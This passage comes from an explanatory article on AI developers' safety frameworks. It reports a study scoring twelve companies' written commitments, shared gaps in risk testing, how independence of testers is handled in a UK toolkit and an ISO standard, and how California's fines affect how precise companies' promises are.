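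Much therefore depends on what the companies have promised. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54%. The scores measure written commitments, so a company may test more or less carefully than it has promised.

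Several of the gaps relate to shared blind spots. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks, because their frameworks concentrate on a fixed list of dangers such as biological weapons and hacking. A danger missing from every list would go untested everywhere. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and without that figure readers can't tell how large a likelihood ratio a company's tests need to reach.

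Other rules mostly treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. Ghanem and Al-Bander note that a UK government toolkit for public-sector AI, published in September 2026, calls for testing by people "independent from the AI project team" but doesn't specify how independent they should be. ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, covers impartiality but not shared technology or the security of the evidence.

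A developer could go further by promising in its framework to use at least three different test families and to publish the controls they all miss. But California's fines apply to breaches of a company's own framework, so a precise promise creates a legal risk that a vague one largely avoids.
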